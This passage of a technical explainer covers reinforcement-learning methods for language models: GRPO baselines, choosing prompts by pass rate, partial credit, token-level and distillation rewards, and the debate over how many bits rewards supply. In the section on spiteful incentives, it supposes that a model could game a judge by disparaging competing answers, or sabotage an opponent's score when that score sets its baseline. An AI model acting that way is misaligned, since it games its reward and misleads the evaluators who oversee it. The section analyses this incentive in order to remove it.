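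In a second experiment, the model answered open-ended requests, and the reward was the quality of its answers multiplied by how much they differed. The untrained model gave an average of 4.3 distinct answers in ten attempts at a request. After training with two outputs per prompt, the average was 2.7 with GRPO and 4.6 with Team-GRPO. When asked to pick a random prime number between 1 and 50, GRPO's model chose 23 in seven of ten attempts, while Team-GRPO's model gave six different primes. GRPO's model produced better single answers, with a quality score of 9.0 against 8.5, as expected from a method that can't use the bonus for variety.

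Win rates within a group also depend on the other outputs, but here GRPO's negative weight does little harm. Each win for one output is a loss for another, so the rewards in a round robin always add up to the same total, and the group mean is constant. Subtracting it can't change the direction of the average update. Team-GRPO would be useless here because no output can raise the group's average win rate, so every advantage would be zero. GRPO distorts the update only when the trainer adds the win rate to an ordinary reward, such as points for correct formatting. In a group of K outputs, it then gives the win rate K/(K − 1) times its intended weight, which is double when K is 2 and 14% too much when K is 8.

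### Gaining from a rival's loss

GRPO's negative weight is an example of a general problem with relative rewards. If each of K competitors is rewarded with its own result minus the average of its rivals' results, it can gain 1/(K − 1) points by lowering one rival's result by a point. That is as much as it would gain by raising its own result by a point if there are two competitors, and a seventh as much if there are eight. Biologists and economists use the term **spite** for harming a rival at one's own expense.

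Caspar Oesterheld's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes the problem in contests between computer programs. In a tournament of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players can cooperate or exploit each other, a program might occasionally get the chance to secretly remove 100 points from its opponent's score. A program that earns money in proportion to its own points has no reason to do this. If only the final ranking counts, it should always do it, even if it must give up a few points of its own. The incentive usually weakens as more programs enter, because a random opponent is less likely to be a close rival. But if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning, matches between them are effectively a pure contest.

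Outputs that a policy writes separately can't sabotage each other in this way, because each is written without access to the others. When each is scored on its own, an output can gain only by being better. If a judge reads two outputs together, however, one could make the other look worse, for example by warning that other answers are unreliable. The danger is more direct when copies of a model interact, as in a negotiation or a game, and the trainer subtracts the opponent's reward as the baseline.

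Oesterheld's remedy is to divide the competitors into two halves. Each program plays only against programs from the other half and is ranked only against programs in its own, so it can't improve its rank by harming an opponent. This makes the ranking less accurate, because with 40 entrants each program meets about 20 opponents instead of 39. The same idea works in training. If the baseline comes from episodes that the output had no part in, it still corrects for the common difficulty of the task, but the policy gains nothing by making its opponents do worse.

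## How pass rates and finer grades change the number of attempts needed

As explained earlier, a group contributes nothing to the update when all its outputs get the same mark. If outputs pass independently with probability p, a group of K has equal marks with probability

pᴷ + (1 − p)ᴷ,

which is the chance that all pass plus the chance that all fail. With eight outputs, this is under 1% at a pass rate of one half and 92% at a pass rate of 0.01. To get one mixed group, with at least one pass and one fail, the trainer must generate K/(1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ) outputs on average.

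| Pass rate | Groups of 8 with equal marks | Outputs per mixed group, K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 5 | 8 | 64 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 12 | 14 | 64 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 102 | 104 | 135 |
| 0.001 or 0.999 | 99.2% | 1,002 | 1,004 | 1,032 |

Outputs in a larger group are less likely to all get the same mark, but on very hard prompts, larger groups don't reduce the number of outputs the trainer needs. If the pass rate is p, getting a pass takes about 1/p attempts on average, however the trainer divides the attempts into groups.

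A different baseline doesn't remove this requirement. Suppose the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and that among passing outputs the push on one parameter has mean m and root-mean-square size s. Over all outputs, the push has mean pm and root-mean-square size √p × s. Since m can't exceed s, the ratio of signal to noise for a single output is at most about √p. Averaging over N outputs multiplies the ratio by √N, so N must reach about 1/p before the signal is as large as the noise. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same requirement. On very easy prompts, the signal comes from the rare failures, so N must reach about 1/(1 − p) instead.

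### Bits per output over the course of training

How much this matters depends on how long the policy spends at each pass rate p. Suppose a task's answer is a single token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the policy starts by guessing at random. The table compares the bits in the correct answer, log₂(1/p), with the average bits in a pass/fail mark, the binary entropy of p.

| Pass rate | Correct answer supplied | Pass/fail mark |
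|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 13.3 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.081 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes the same amount of computation, the policy spends four-fifths of its training below a pass rate of 0.1, mostly at rates where a mark carries almost no information. Marks look adequate on an ordinary scale of pass rates because they carry at least 0.47 bits everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, which is most of that scale.

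The result depends heavily on that assumption. If the pass rate instead rises as a power of the total computation, each tenfold increase in the pass rate multiplies the total computation by a fixed factor. Most of the computation then goes to the last stage, where marks are informative.

On average, the correct answer carries at least as much information as the mark, because anyone who knows the answer can work out the mark. Above a pass rate of one half, the two formulas give a lower figure for the answer than for the mark. At 0.9, for example, they give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the mark. But the figure for the answer applies only when the policy's most likely answer is correct, and a different correct answer would carry much more information.

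Learning per unit of computation depends on the bits per output multiplied by the outputs per unit of computation. A reasoning model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives one grade, whereas training on supplied text provides a target at every token.

In practice, developers avoid the pass rates at which marks carry the least information. They first train the model on ordinary text, which raises the pass rate enough to make marks informative. They can then present problems in order of difficulty. In games, a policy that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, so each result carries close to one bit of information.

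### Spending outputs where the result is uncertain

The simplest fix for groups whose outputs all get the same mark is to discard them and generate new groups until the batch is full, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. Every update then uses only mixed groups, but the trainer still spends compute generating the discarded outputs.

Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, test each prompt on a few outputs before generating a full group. Their method, Pilot-Commit, starts with three times as many prompts as it needs. For groups of 64, it generates 16 outputs per prompt and estimates the pass rate. Prompts with a pass rate between 12.5% and 75% qualify for another 48 outputs, and the policy trains on all 64. The method postpones harder prompts and skips easier ones. The range extends further towards hard prompts because prompts become easier as the policy learns,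 so a hard one is likely to become informative later. If all 16 test outputs pass, it removes the prompt permanently.

The target range reflects how the size of GRPO's update depends on the standard deviation of the marks, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. The standard deviation is 0.5 at a pass rate of 0.5 and about 0.1 at a pass rate of 0.01.

Kim and colleagues trained four Qwen models on mathematics problems and counted how many outputs each method generated before reaching a target accuracy, usually GRPO's best result.

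| Millions of outputs to reach the target | Group size | Pilot-Commit | GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model | 128 | 10.57 | 15.97 | 42.02 |
| 4B model | 64 | 1.66 | 2.50 | never |
| 8B model | 64 | 1.04 | 1.56 | 2.70 |
| 14B model | 64 | 2.15 | 4.10 | 4.92 |

GRPO needed 1.5 to 1.9 times as many outputs as Pilot-Commit. DAPO, which discards some groups after generating them, needed more outputs than GRPO in every case. With groups of 16, Pilot-Commit used half of each group for the test, and its advantage over GRPO fell to between 1.0 and 1.4 times.

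Using smaller groups reduced the number of outputs needed more than choosing prompts well did. Ordinary GRPO brought the 8B model to 47.1% accuracy after 0.63 million outputs with groups of 16, but took 1.56 million to reach 47.3% with groups of 64.

On the 14B model, a Pilot-Commit step took 299 seconds and a GRPO step took 248, because Pilot-Commit generated 1.5 times as many outputs per step. But Pilot-Commit reached the target in about 175 steps, compared with GRPO's 500, which works out to about 15 hours instead of 34.

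In *sGPO*, Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measure pass rates only once, before training. The starting model writes eight outputs for each problem. They drop problems on which more than three-quarters of the outputs pass and keep a tenth of those on which none do. Each remaining problem gets a group of about 1/p outputs, where p is its pass rate, so that about one is expected to pass. This means eight outputs at a pass rate of 1/8, four at 1/4 and two for easier problems. Training then goes from easy problems to hard ones.

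The group size is a rule of thumb. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each of n passes in a group of K has an advantage of √((K − n)/n). In a group of eight, the advantage is 2.6 for a single pass and 1 for each of four passes, so each additional pass adds less. But at a pass rate of 1/8, 34% of groups of eight contain no passes.

The next table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with accuracy averaged over five competition tests. One exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. GRESO skips prompts whose attempts all got the same mark earlier in training, and Knapsack RL uses earlier results to set the number of attempts for each prompt.

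| Method | Computation, exaFLOPs | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 6.6 |
| DAPO | 22.3 | 12.9 |
| GRESO | 21.9 | 11.9 |
| Knapsack RL | 20.1 | 13.1 |
| sGPO | 8.9 | 13.8 |

These averages come from the individual test scores. The paper reports averages about two points higher for DAPO, Knapsack RL and sGPO, but their order is the same. sGPO's 8.9 exaFLOPs include 1.6 for the initial measurement. About 69% of the saving came from dropping problems and the rest from smaller groups.

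Dropping problems did not by itself improve accuracy. On the AIME 2024 competition, the full method scored 31.0% and DAPO 29.8%, but filtering with a fixed group size of eight scored 27.5%. Dropping all the unsolved problems lowered the full method's score to 28.3%. Eight failed attempts don't show that a problem is hopeless, because a model that solves a problem one time in twenty will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

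Sudalairaj and colleagues measured the pass rates again after one pass through the data and updated their selection of problems. Surprisingly, training on the updated selection lowered accuracy to about 25%, while continuing with the old one raised it to about 32%. They think the new selection focused too much on hard problems. The share of problems the model nearly always solved had risen from 9% to 34%, so the update removed many more of them. Kim and colleagues also removed solved problems as training went on, without losing accuracy. They removed a problem only if every test output passed, and this cut the outputs generated per step by 23%.

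### Partial credit

A trainer can also make use of groups that all pass or all fail by grading the outputs more finely. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, do this for robots, whose attempts are expensive to run. An attempt's reward is

success + λ × quality,

where success is 1 or 0, quality runs from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.2. The default quality score measures how hard the robot bumped into objects it wasn't supposed to touch. Failures score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so the worst success still beats the best failure.

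Deng and colleagues prove that adding quality scores in this way never increases the number of attempts per usable group. A group with both successes and failures always has unequal rewards, because the reward ranges for success and failure don't overlap. A group with only one outcome has equal rewards only if all its quality scores tie. If exact ties never happen, every group is usable. In that case, at a pass rate of 0.1, pass/fail rewards need 1.76 times as many attempts as the finer rewards with groups of eight, and 2.91 times as many with groups of four.

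The theorem counts groups that produce an update, whether or not the update is useful, so it would still hold if a random number replaced the quality score. When every attempt in a group fails, the update improves only quality. That helps the robot succeed only if the changes that improve quality also tend to improve success. Deng and colleagues make this assumption and tested it by training.

On four simulated tasks, with five runs each, Prism-GRPO matched GRPO's best success rate with 22 to 56% fewer attempts. On the pot-lifting task, GRPO at first discarded 70% of its batches, while Prism-GRPO discarded almost none. Random scores sometimes sped up early learning but were unreliable. The target in this comparison was a success rate discounted for collisions. Random scores never reached it on the pot task. On a second task, they reached it with 24 or 33% fewer attempts at low values of λ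 but failed to reach it at higher values. Measuring quality from the simulator's records added 0.04% to training time, and using a vision-language model as the judge added 4.8%.

Partial credit must also keep its small weight. Suppose four failures have quality scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With λ = 0.2, subtracting the mean gives them advantages of +0.08, 0, 0 and −0.08, whereas a single success among four pass/fail marks gets +0.75. Dividing by the standard deviation would change the failures' advantages to +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and the single success's to +1.73. Because λ would cancel out in a group of failures, Deng and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation.

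*TSPO* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit to language models that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Of 51,713 test attempts by a Qwen model, 41,621 ended in a wrong answer, but in 62% of these the right answer had appeared in the search results. TSPO gives these near misses credit for every step up to the search that first returned the right answer. This requires no judge, but the right answer must be known and must appear in the documents.

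During training with groups of five, at least 40% of groups contained only wrong answers. Giving partial credit in those groups alone raised average accuracy on four sets of multi-step questions from 25.4% to 30.0%. Giving it in all groups raised accuracy to 29.5%. Almost all the benefit therefore came from groups that would otherwise have produced no update. Time per step rose by 10% for a 3B model and fell by 3% for a 7B model.

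### Marks on words and phrases

A single score for a long output doesn't show which part earned it. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks individual phrases. OpenAI's GPT-4o reasons about an output, then writes a critique and lists the good and bad phrases. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learns to do the same. During training, tokens in good phrases get a reward of +1, tokens in bad phrases get −1, and the rest get 0. PPO then computes a separate advantage for each token.

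Wang and colleagues compared this with coarser and finer feedback for an 8B Llama model. The summary scores measure overlap with human-written summaries, and the code scores are averages over four tests.

| Feedback | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Programs correct, % |
|---|---|---|
| Human examples only | 0.195 | – |
| One score per output | 0.262 | 62.5 |
| One score per step | 0.254 | 60.3 |
| Marks on most tokens | 0.196 | – |
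| Marks on phrases, without reasoning first | 0.275 | 59.2 |
| Marks on phrases, with reasoning first | 0.291 | 66.1 |

The best version of phrase marking beat a single score on both tasks and learned to summarise 22% faster. But the most detailed feedback performed worst, producing summaries barely better than those from training on human examples alone. That evaluator marked about 70% of tokens, mostly function words such as "the", while the selective evaluator marked about 30%. If the extra marks are random, and the tokens' gradients have similar lengths and unrelated directions, noise makes up 40/70, or 57%, of the squared length of the update.

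Selective marks can also do harm. When GPT-4o marked phrases without reasoning first, the model trained on those marks wrote fewer correct programs than with one score per output. Even when GPT-4o reasoned first, it had marked as good only 58% of the summary tokens that the reward model marked as good. Finer feedback gives the evaluator more chances to be wrong, and marking a good token as bad makes the model less likely to produce it.

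The extra detail adds little work once training is under way, because the reward model processes each output only once. Most of the added work is in collecting GPT-4o's critiques to train the reward model.

### Written criticism

Converting a critique into marks of +1 and −1 discards most of its content, such as why a step is wrong and what to try instead. Song and colleagues keep the text by having the policy attempt a problem, receive a written critique and try again with the critique in its prompt. The aim is to improve the first attempt, because users of the finished model won't supply critiques.

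One method, self-distillation, trains the policy to produce the improved second attempt without seeing the critique. Suppose one of eight first attempts passes, and all eight second attempts pass after the critiques. If the baseline is the mean reward of the second attempts, every advantage is zero, and this happens more often as the critiques get better. Song and colleagues therefore subtract the mean reward of the first attempts, which gives every second attempt an advantage of 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

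The other method, feedback modelling, also trains the policy to predict the critique of its own output. Every token of the critique is then a training target, even when all the attempts fail.

They trained an 8B Llama model with critiques from a Qwen model of 235 billion parameters. The table gives first-attempt accuracy.

| Accuracy, % | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO over both attempts | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
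|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The gains were very large on the puzzles, where the starting model almost always failed, and much smaller on mathematics. Putting critiques in the prompt and running ordinary GRPO over both attempts barely improved the first attempt, because the policy learned to use the critique rather than to solve problems without it.

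Replacing the critique with a sentence that only said whether the answer was correct made self-distillation worse, so the gains depended on the content of the critique and not just on the second try. But the critic had 29 times as many parameters as the policy, so some of the gain may come from learning from a stronger model. Each training example also requires up to two outputs and a critique from a large model. The results compare accuracy after training, not the number of outputs needed to reach a given accuracy.

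### A teacher that scores every token

If a stronger model is available, it can grade the policy's outputs directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes such a method. The policy, called the student, writes an output. The teacher reads it and computes the probability that it would have written each token at that point. The reward for a token is

log₂(teacher's probability / student's probability).

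If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5, the reward is −3.32 bits when the teacher gives it 0.05 and +0.68 bits when the teacher gives it 0.8. The average reward over the student's own choices is minus the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so maximizing it makes the student imitate the teacher.

This feedback does not depend on the pass rate. A student that fails every problem still gets a reward for every token, and one output per prompt is enough because the reward doesn't use a group baseline. The student also learns from its own mistakes, whereas a student that only copies the teacher's finished solutions never practises recovering from errors the teacher wouldn't have made.

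The reported savings are large but vary with the comparison. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, reports that a model reached 70% on AIME 2024 with 1,800 GPU hours, compared with 17,920 for reinforcement learning. That is a factor of about 10, rather than the 30 in the headline. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about later work on the method, puts the gain over reinforcement learning at 50 to 100 times. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Thinking Machines result as independent confirmation of an earlier one by the developers of Qwen3. These comparisons apply only if a suitable teacher already exists. Song and colleagues point out that distillation can't train the most advanced models, which have no stronger model to learn from.

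Token-level scores from a teacher don't always help either. The same blog post describes them as surprisingly brittle on long tasks, and Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, consider it an open question when they help and when they harm. A teacher's probability measures how likely the teacher was to write a token, not whether the token helps solve the problem, so a student that takes a valid but unusual route gets low scores along the way.

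### Scores in the right order but too close together

Graded scores rarely tie across a whole group, but nearly equal scores cause a milder form of the same problem. For any parameter, the average gradient is the covariance between the reward and that parameter's component of ∇ log π. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the gradient must be small when the rewards barely vary.

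Razin and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model can rank outputs correctly and still lead to slow learning because it gives them nearly the same scores.

The toy policy writes A, B, C or D with equal probability, and their true scores are 9, 8, 3 and 2. Suppose one reward model scores them 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00, which is the correct order, and another scores them 8, 9, 3 and 2, which wrongly puts B above A. At the same small step size, training with the second model raises the average true score 277 times as fast as training with the first, despite this error.

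A larger step size, or dividing by the standard deviation, would correct for compressed scores if the compression were equal on every prompt and the scores contained no noise. But if each score also has a random error of 0.05, five times the gap between neighbouring outputs, the division magnifies the error along with the signal. Compressed scores also weaken the reward relative to the KL penalty, which then keeps the policy close to its starting point unless the trainer reduces the penalty too.

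The spread of scores within a group depends on both the policy and the reward model. A reward model that mainly distinguishes polite answers from rude ones gives widely spread scores to a policy that writes both. It gives nearly equal scores to a policy that is always polite, even if it still ranks the answers correctly. The usual accuracy test for reward models doesn't measure this spread, because it only counts how often they score the better of two outputs higher. A trainer can check for nearly equal scores before training by sampling a few groups of outputs from the policy and comparing the spread within each group with how much the scores change when the evaluator scores the same outputs again.

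## Whether few bits mean slow learning

The methods in the last section try to get more out of each output, because a single mark on a long output carries so little information. Some researchers draw a broader conclusion: reinforcement learning, the family of methods that train a policy on rewards, must be a very inefficient way to teach a model anything. The argument runs as follows:

1. A pass/fail mark carries at most one bit, however long the output.
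2. In **pretraining**, the first stage of training, the model predicts every token of a large body of existing text, and each token gives it a bit or more.
3. Processing a token takes roughly the same computation in both cases.
4. Reinforcement learning therefore supplies far fewer bits for the same computation, so the model must learn far less.

The conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a model learns the same amount from every bit, whatever its source. Most of the dispute is about whether this is true.

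### Ord's figures

The philosopher Toby Ord quantifies the argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Language models choose each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so a token can carry at most about 16 bits. A learner that already knows how common each token is would gain about 11 bits from each one. Once pretraining is well under way, the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable, and Ord estimates that it then carries about 3 bits. Thinking Machines uses a lower figure of around 1 bit.

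For reinforcement learning, Ord starts from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its first version wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME competition, and a later version wrote 23,000. If each mark requires more than 10,000 tokens, the policy receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents working on long tasks such as software engineering, Ord guesses a million tokens per attempt, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. These limits are 30,000 and 3 million times smaller than 3 bits per token. Ord's own summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

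Ord checks the pretraining estimate against the size of GPT-4, which he puts at 10¹² parameters trained on 10¹³ tokens. At about 30 bits per parameter, the model can store 3 bits per token, which matches the estimate. But this assumes that every bit of a parameter is useful storage. Thinking Machines cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter, at which rate GPT-4 would retain 0.2 bits per token. That is still 2,000 times the limit for marks on 10,000-token outputs, so Ord's comparison still holds.

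Ord notes that his figures are upper limits and that a learner may fall well short of them. Scores for partial success could raise the limit for reinforcement learning. He also accepts that some bits are more valuable than others. Success at a task nearly always matters to that task, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment hardly matters.

The debate involves four quantities that are easy to confuse:

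- **Bits received** are the most that the feedback could tell the learner. Ord's figures measure these.
- **Relevant bits** are the part that helps with the task the trainer cares about. The main reply to Ord's argument concerns these, but it puts no number on them.
- **Stored bits** are the size of the final change to the model's weights, after compression. Experiments with very small updates put limits on these.
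- **Improvement per unit of computation** is what a trainer pays for. None of the other three determines it.

### How small an update can be

If rewards carry little information, a small update to the model's weights should be able to hold it. **Low-rank adaptation**, or **LoRA**, provides a way to test this. A layer of a model might have a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps those weights fixed and trains two thin strips of numbers, whose product it adds to the grid. The rank is the width of the strips, so at rank 1 they contain only 8,192 numbers in total.

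Thinking Machines compared such adapters with training all the weights. Its main reinforcement learning tests used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, because the Qwen models had been pretrained on mathematical data. On two sets of mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training, within experimental noise. A Qwen model trained on a larger and harder set had almost identical learning curves at every adapter size. In supervised training, however, where the model imitates supplied text, small adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded their capacity. *Tina*, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with LoRA, also reports results competitive with other reasoning models built on the same base, at a small fraction of the computing cost.

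Thinking Machines had expected this, because the 320,000 bits it counted for one of these runs are far fewer than even a rank-1 adapter can hold. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a related model trained by reinforcement learning alone, learned from 5.3 million outputs and so received at most 5.3 million bits. By the same reasoning, Thinking Machines predicts that a small adapter could reproduce the result. If each problem had a single correct answer, the whole run provided at most 1.4 million bits, because the 16 outputs per problem would together have carried at most log₂ 17 = 4.09 bits.

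A rank-1 adapter is still large compared with the signal, so these experiments don't show how little the policy needed to change. Morris and colleagues trained far fewer numbers with a method called TinyLoRA. It multiplies a handful of trainable numbers by fixed random matrices and applies the result along the main directions of the existing weights. Many layers can share the same numbers, so even one number can alter the whole model in a fixed pattern.

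In the best-known result, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, after GRPO trained only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, those numbers take up 208 bits, or 26 bytes. Training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four outputs per problem each time, giving 90,000 marks. The final update could therefore store only a tiny fraction of the bits that the marks could have carried.

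The size of the gain depends on the untrained model's accuracy, for which the paper gives two figures. The text gives 76%, but a results table gives 88.2% and lists 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. If the model started at 88.2%, most of the apparent 15-point gain disappears. In the table, which covers models trained on harder problems, training 13 numbers raised the 7B model's GSM8K accuracy only from 88.2% to 91.8%.

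Averages over the table's six tests are better evidence, because five of the tests left more room for improvement.

| Numbers trained | 3B model, average accuracy in % | 7B model, average accuracy in % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 40.3 |
| 16 (3B) or 13 (7B) | 37.1 | 50.1 |
| 252 or 196 | 45.0 | 53.2 |
| 504 or 392 | 46.1 | 54.4 |
| All | 48.0 | 55.2 |

The larger model got about two-thirds of the improvement from full training with just 13 numbers, while the smaller model got less than a third with 16. These shares are approximate because the figures for untrained and fully trained models come from an earlier study.

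Supervised training did much worse than reinforcement learning when it could adjust so few numbers. On GSM8K, it reached 83% with 13 numbers, compared with 91% for reinforcement learning. With 120 numbers, the scores were 84% and 95%. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to irrelevant detail in the worked solutions, which a small update cannot store. But the solutions also came from another source, while reinforcement learning used the model's own outputs, so the comparison changes both the kind of feedback and who wrote the text.

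### Updates short enough to guarantee accuracy

A small update also limits how much a model can have memorised. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turn this into a guarantee. If an update takes C bits to describe and training used m problems, then accuracy on new problems from the same source is unlikely to fall below training accuracy by more than about

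√(C × ln 2 / (2m)).

There are only 2ᶜ possible updates of C bits, so it is unlikely that any of them would do well on a very large set of problems by luck alone.

Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Each update consisted of 3,984 numbers, rounded to five levels, and compressed to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits depending on the subject, less than a kilobyte. For mathematics, C was 7,726 and m was 456,285, so the formula gives a margin of 7.7 percentage points. The margin rises to about 11 points after allowing for randomness in the model's outputs and for estimating training accuracy from only 4,096 problems.

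The guaranteed accuracy, at 95% confidence, was still 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's measured accuracy. Bridgewater AIA Labs' summary of the work, *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), describes even a rank-1 adapter as more than 500 times too large for a useful guarantee.

These bounds measure only stored bits. Zhu and colleagues first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with a much larger adapter. They then used the teacher to score every token that the small-update model wrote, as in the distillation method described earlier. The formula doesn't count this search, because it depends only on the final update and its accuracy. Finding an update that fits in a few thousand bits could therefore require more than a few thousand bits of feedback.

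### Why the update can be small

If the feedback contained little information, we would expect a small update. But a small update would also be enough if the base model (the model before this training) already had the ability and needed only a slight adjustment.

The compression results favour the second explanation. The small-update models learned from feedback on every token, which can carry far more information than a mark, yet their updates still fitted into less than a kilobyte. So a small update doesn't require a low-information signal.

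Differences between models also support this. Morris and colleagues found that, with the same kind of reward, Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With fewer than five trained numbers, Llama barely improved. They suggest that the model already had the knowledge needed for these problems and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Qwen may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. All their experiments used mathematics, so other subjects may require larger updates.

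Some of the gains may also come from learning an answer format. In the database task of Zhu and colleagues, a query counted only if the model placed it between the required markers. A model that writes good queries but omits the markers can score much higher by learning that one simple rule.

### Bits about the task and bits about everything else

The main reply to Ord's argument starts from the speed of reinforcement learning in practice, where gains often appear within tens of steps. With 64 problems per step and eight outputs per problem, as in the runs of Zhu and colleagues, ten steps supply at most 5,120 bits. At Ord's 3 bits per token, that equals about 1,700 tokens of pretraining text, or roughly three pages. Training on three ordinary pages would be unlikely to make a model noticeably better at mathematics.

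According to the reply, reinforcement learning receives far fewer bits than training on text, but nearly all of them are relevant. A reward concerns success at the task, which is exactly what the trainer wants. Most bits in ordinary text concern something else, such as which synonym a writer chose. Those bits push the parameters in directions unrelated to the task, which can obscure the few bits that matter.

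Some bits also improve a model more than others. Suppose a model knows 1,024 ways to approach a problem, and one of them, such as checking each step, works best on every problem. Identifying that approach takes only 10 bits, though noisy marks would make it slower to find. Suppose instead that the model must learn a million unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely answers. That takes 10 million bits, nearly twice the maximum that the 5.3 million marks in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run could carry. Learning the facts from marks would take far longer still, because the model would have to search blindly, as described earlier, whereas a text could state them.

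Fine-tuning a policy on its own successful outputs provides a target at every token, yet the policy does not learn thousands of times faster than it does with GRPO. This is weaker evidence for the reply than it looks because, as explained earlier, the policy's own outputs add no bits about the target beyond which ones passed. The comparison rules out counting every token as new information, but it doesn't test whether additional information would help.

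Part of Ord's argument still holds despite this reply. When a model learns from scratch, almost no output succeeds, and the rewards must supply everything the model learns. Early game-playing systems needed enormous amounts of practice even for simple games, and no one could teach a model English by marking random strings of letters as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning works quickly on language models because pretraining has already supplied the information that brings them close to the desired behaviour. Developers often add a stage called **mid-training**, which uses text chosen to resemble the tasks ahead, so that some outputs already succeed when reinforcement learning begins.

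### Gains without any information about correctness

An extreme test is to reward outputs at random, which gives the model no information about which answers are right. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo, a model whose developers publish versions from different stages of its training, and synthetic arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised.

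The experiment compared one version of the model from the end of pretraining with another that had seen 5 billion more tokens of mid-training text. Both learned from the same stored outputs with the same random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

| Outputs written by | Version trained | Accuracy before, % | Average gain, points | Best final accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | +0.6 | 9.5 |
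| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | +4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | +2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | +13.7 | 57.0 |

The later version gained more on average from the same feedback, even though it carried no information about correctness. Unlike the averages, the highest scores need some caution, because choosing the best of 16 runs by testing them can add as much as 4 bits of information.

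The prompt also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one version's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. They argue that random updates sometimes strengthen useful behaviour that the prompt brings out.

A mathematical question already determines its answer, so in Shannon's sense the answer adds no information for someone who has the question and unlimited time to calculate. The model needs the ability to work the answer out, and training can improve that ability, or bring out one the model already has, without telling it any answers. The number of bits received therefore does not limit how much accuracy can rise.

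With correct rewards, too, the starting model can matter more than the bit count. Two versions of OLMo each solved 3.5% of the problems before training, so each mark carried at most 0.22 bits at first. In their best runs, one version reached 8.5% and the other 55%.

### Learning speed and breadth

More feedback per output helps, but by much less than the number of bits suggests. The savings from distillation described earlier were around 10 to 100 times, whereas feedback on every token of a 10,000-token output might be expected to make training thousands of times faster if speed were proportional to bits. In the mathematics runs of Zhu and colleagues, the teacher's scores led to 10% higher training rewards than reinforcement learning with the same small update and number of steps.

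Thinking Machines limits its claim of about one bit per output to policy-gradient methods. An algorithm that also learns to predict what its environment will do next could get much more information from the same attempt. This could matter a great deal for long tasks, because an agent that works for days sees thousands of results, even if it receives only one grade at the end.

Ord attributes the success of reinforcement learning to its narrowness. He expects the shortage of bits to show up in the many tasks that developers don't train on, rather than in the ones they do. Pretraining taught models about many subjects, including fashion and Ming dynasty politics, whereas rewards for mathematics may improve little beyond mathematics. Measuring progress only on the trained task would miss this limitation.

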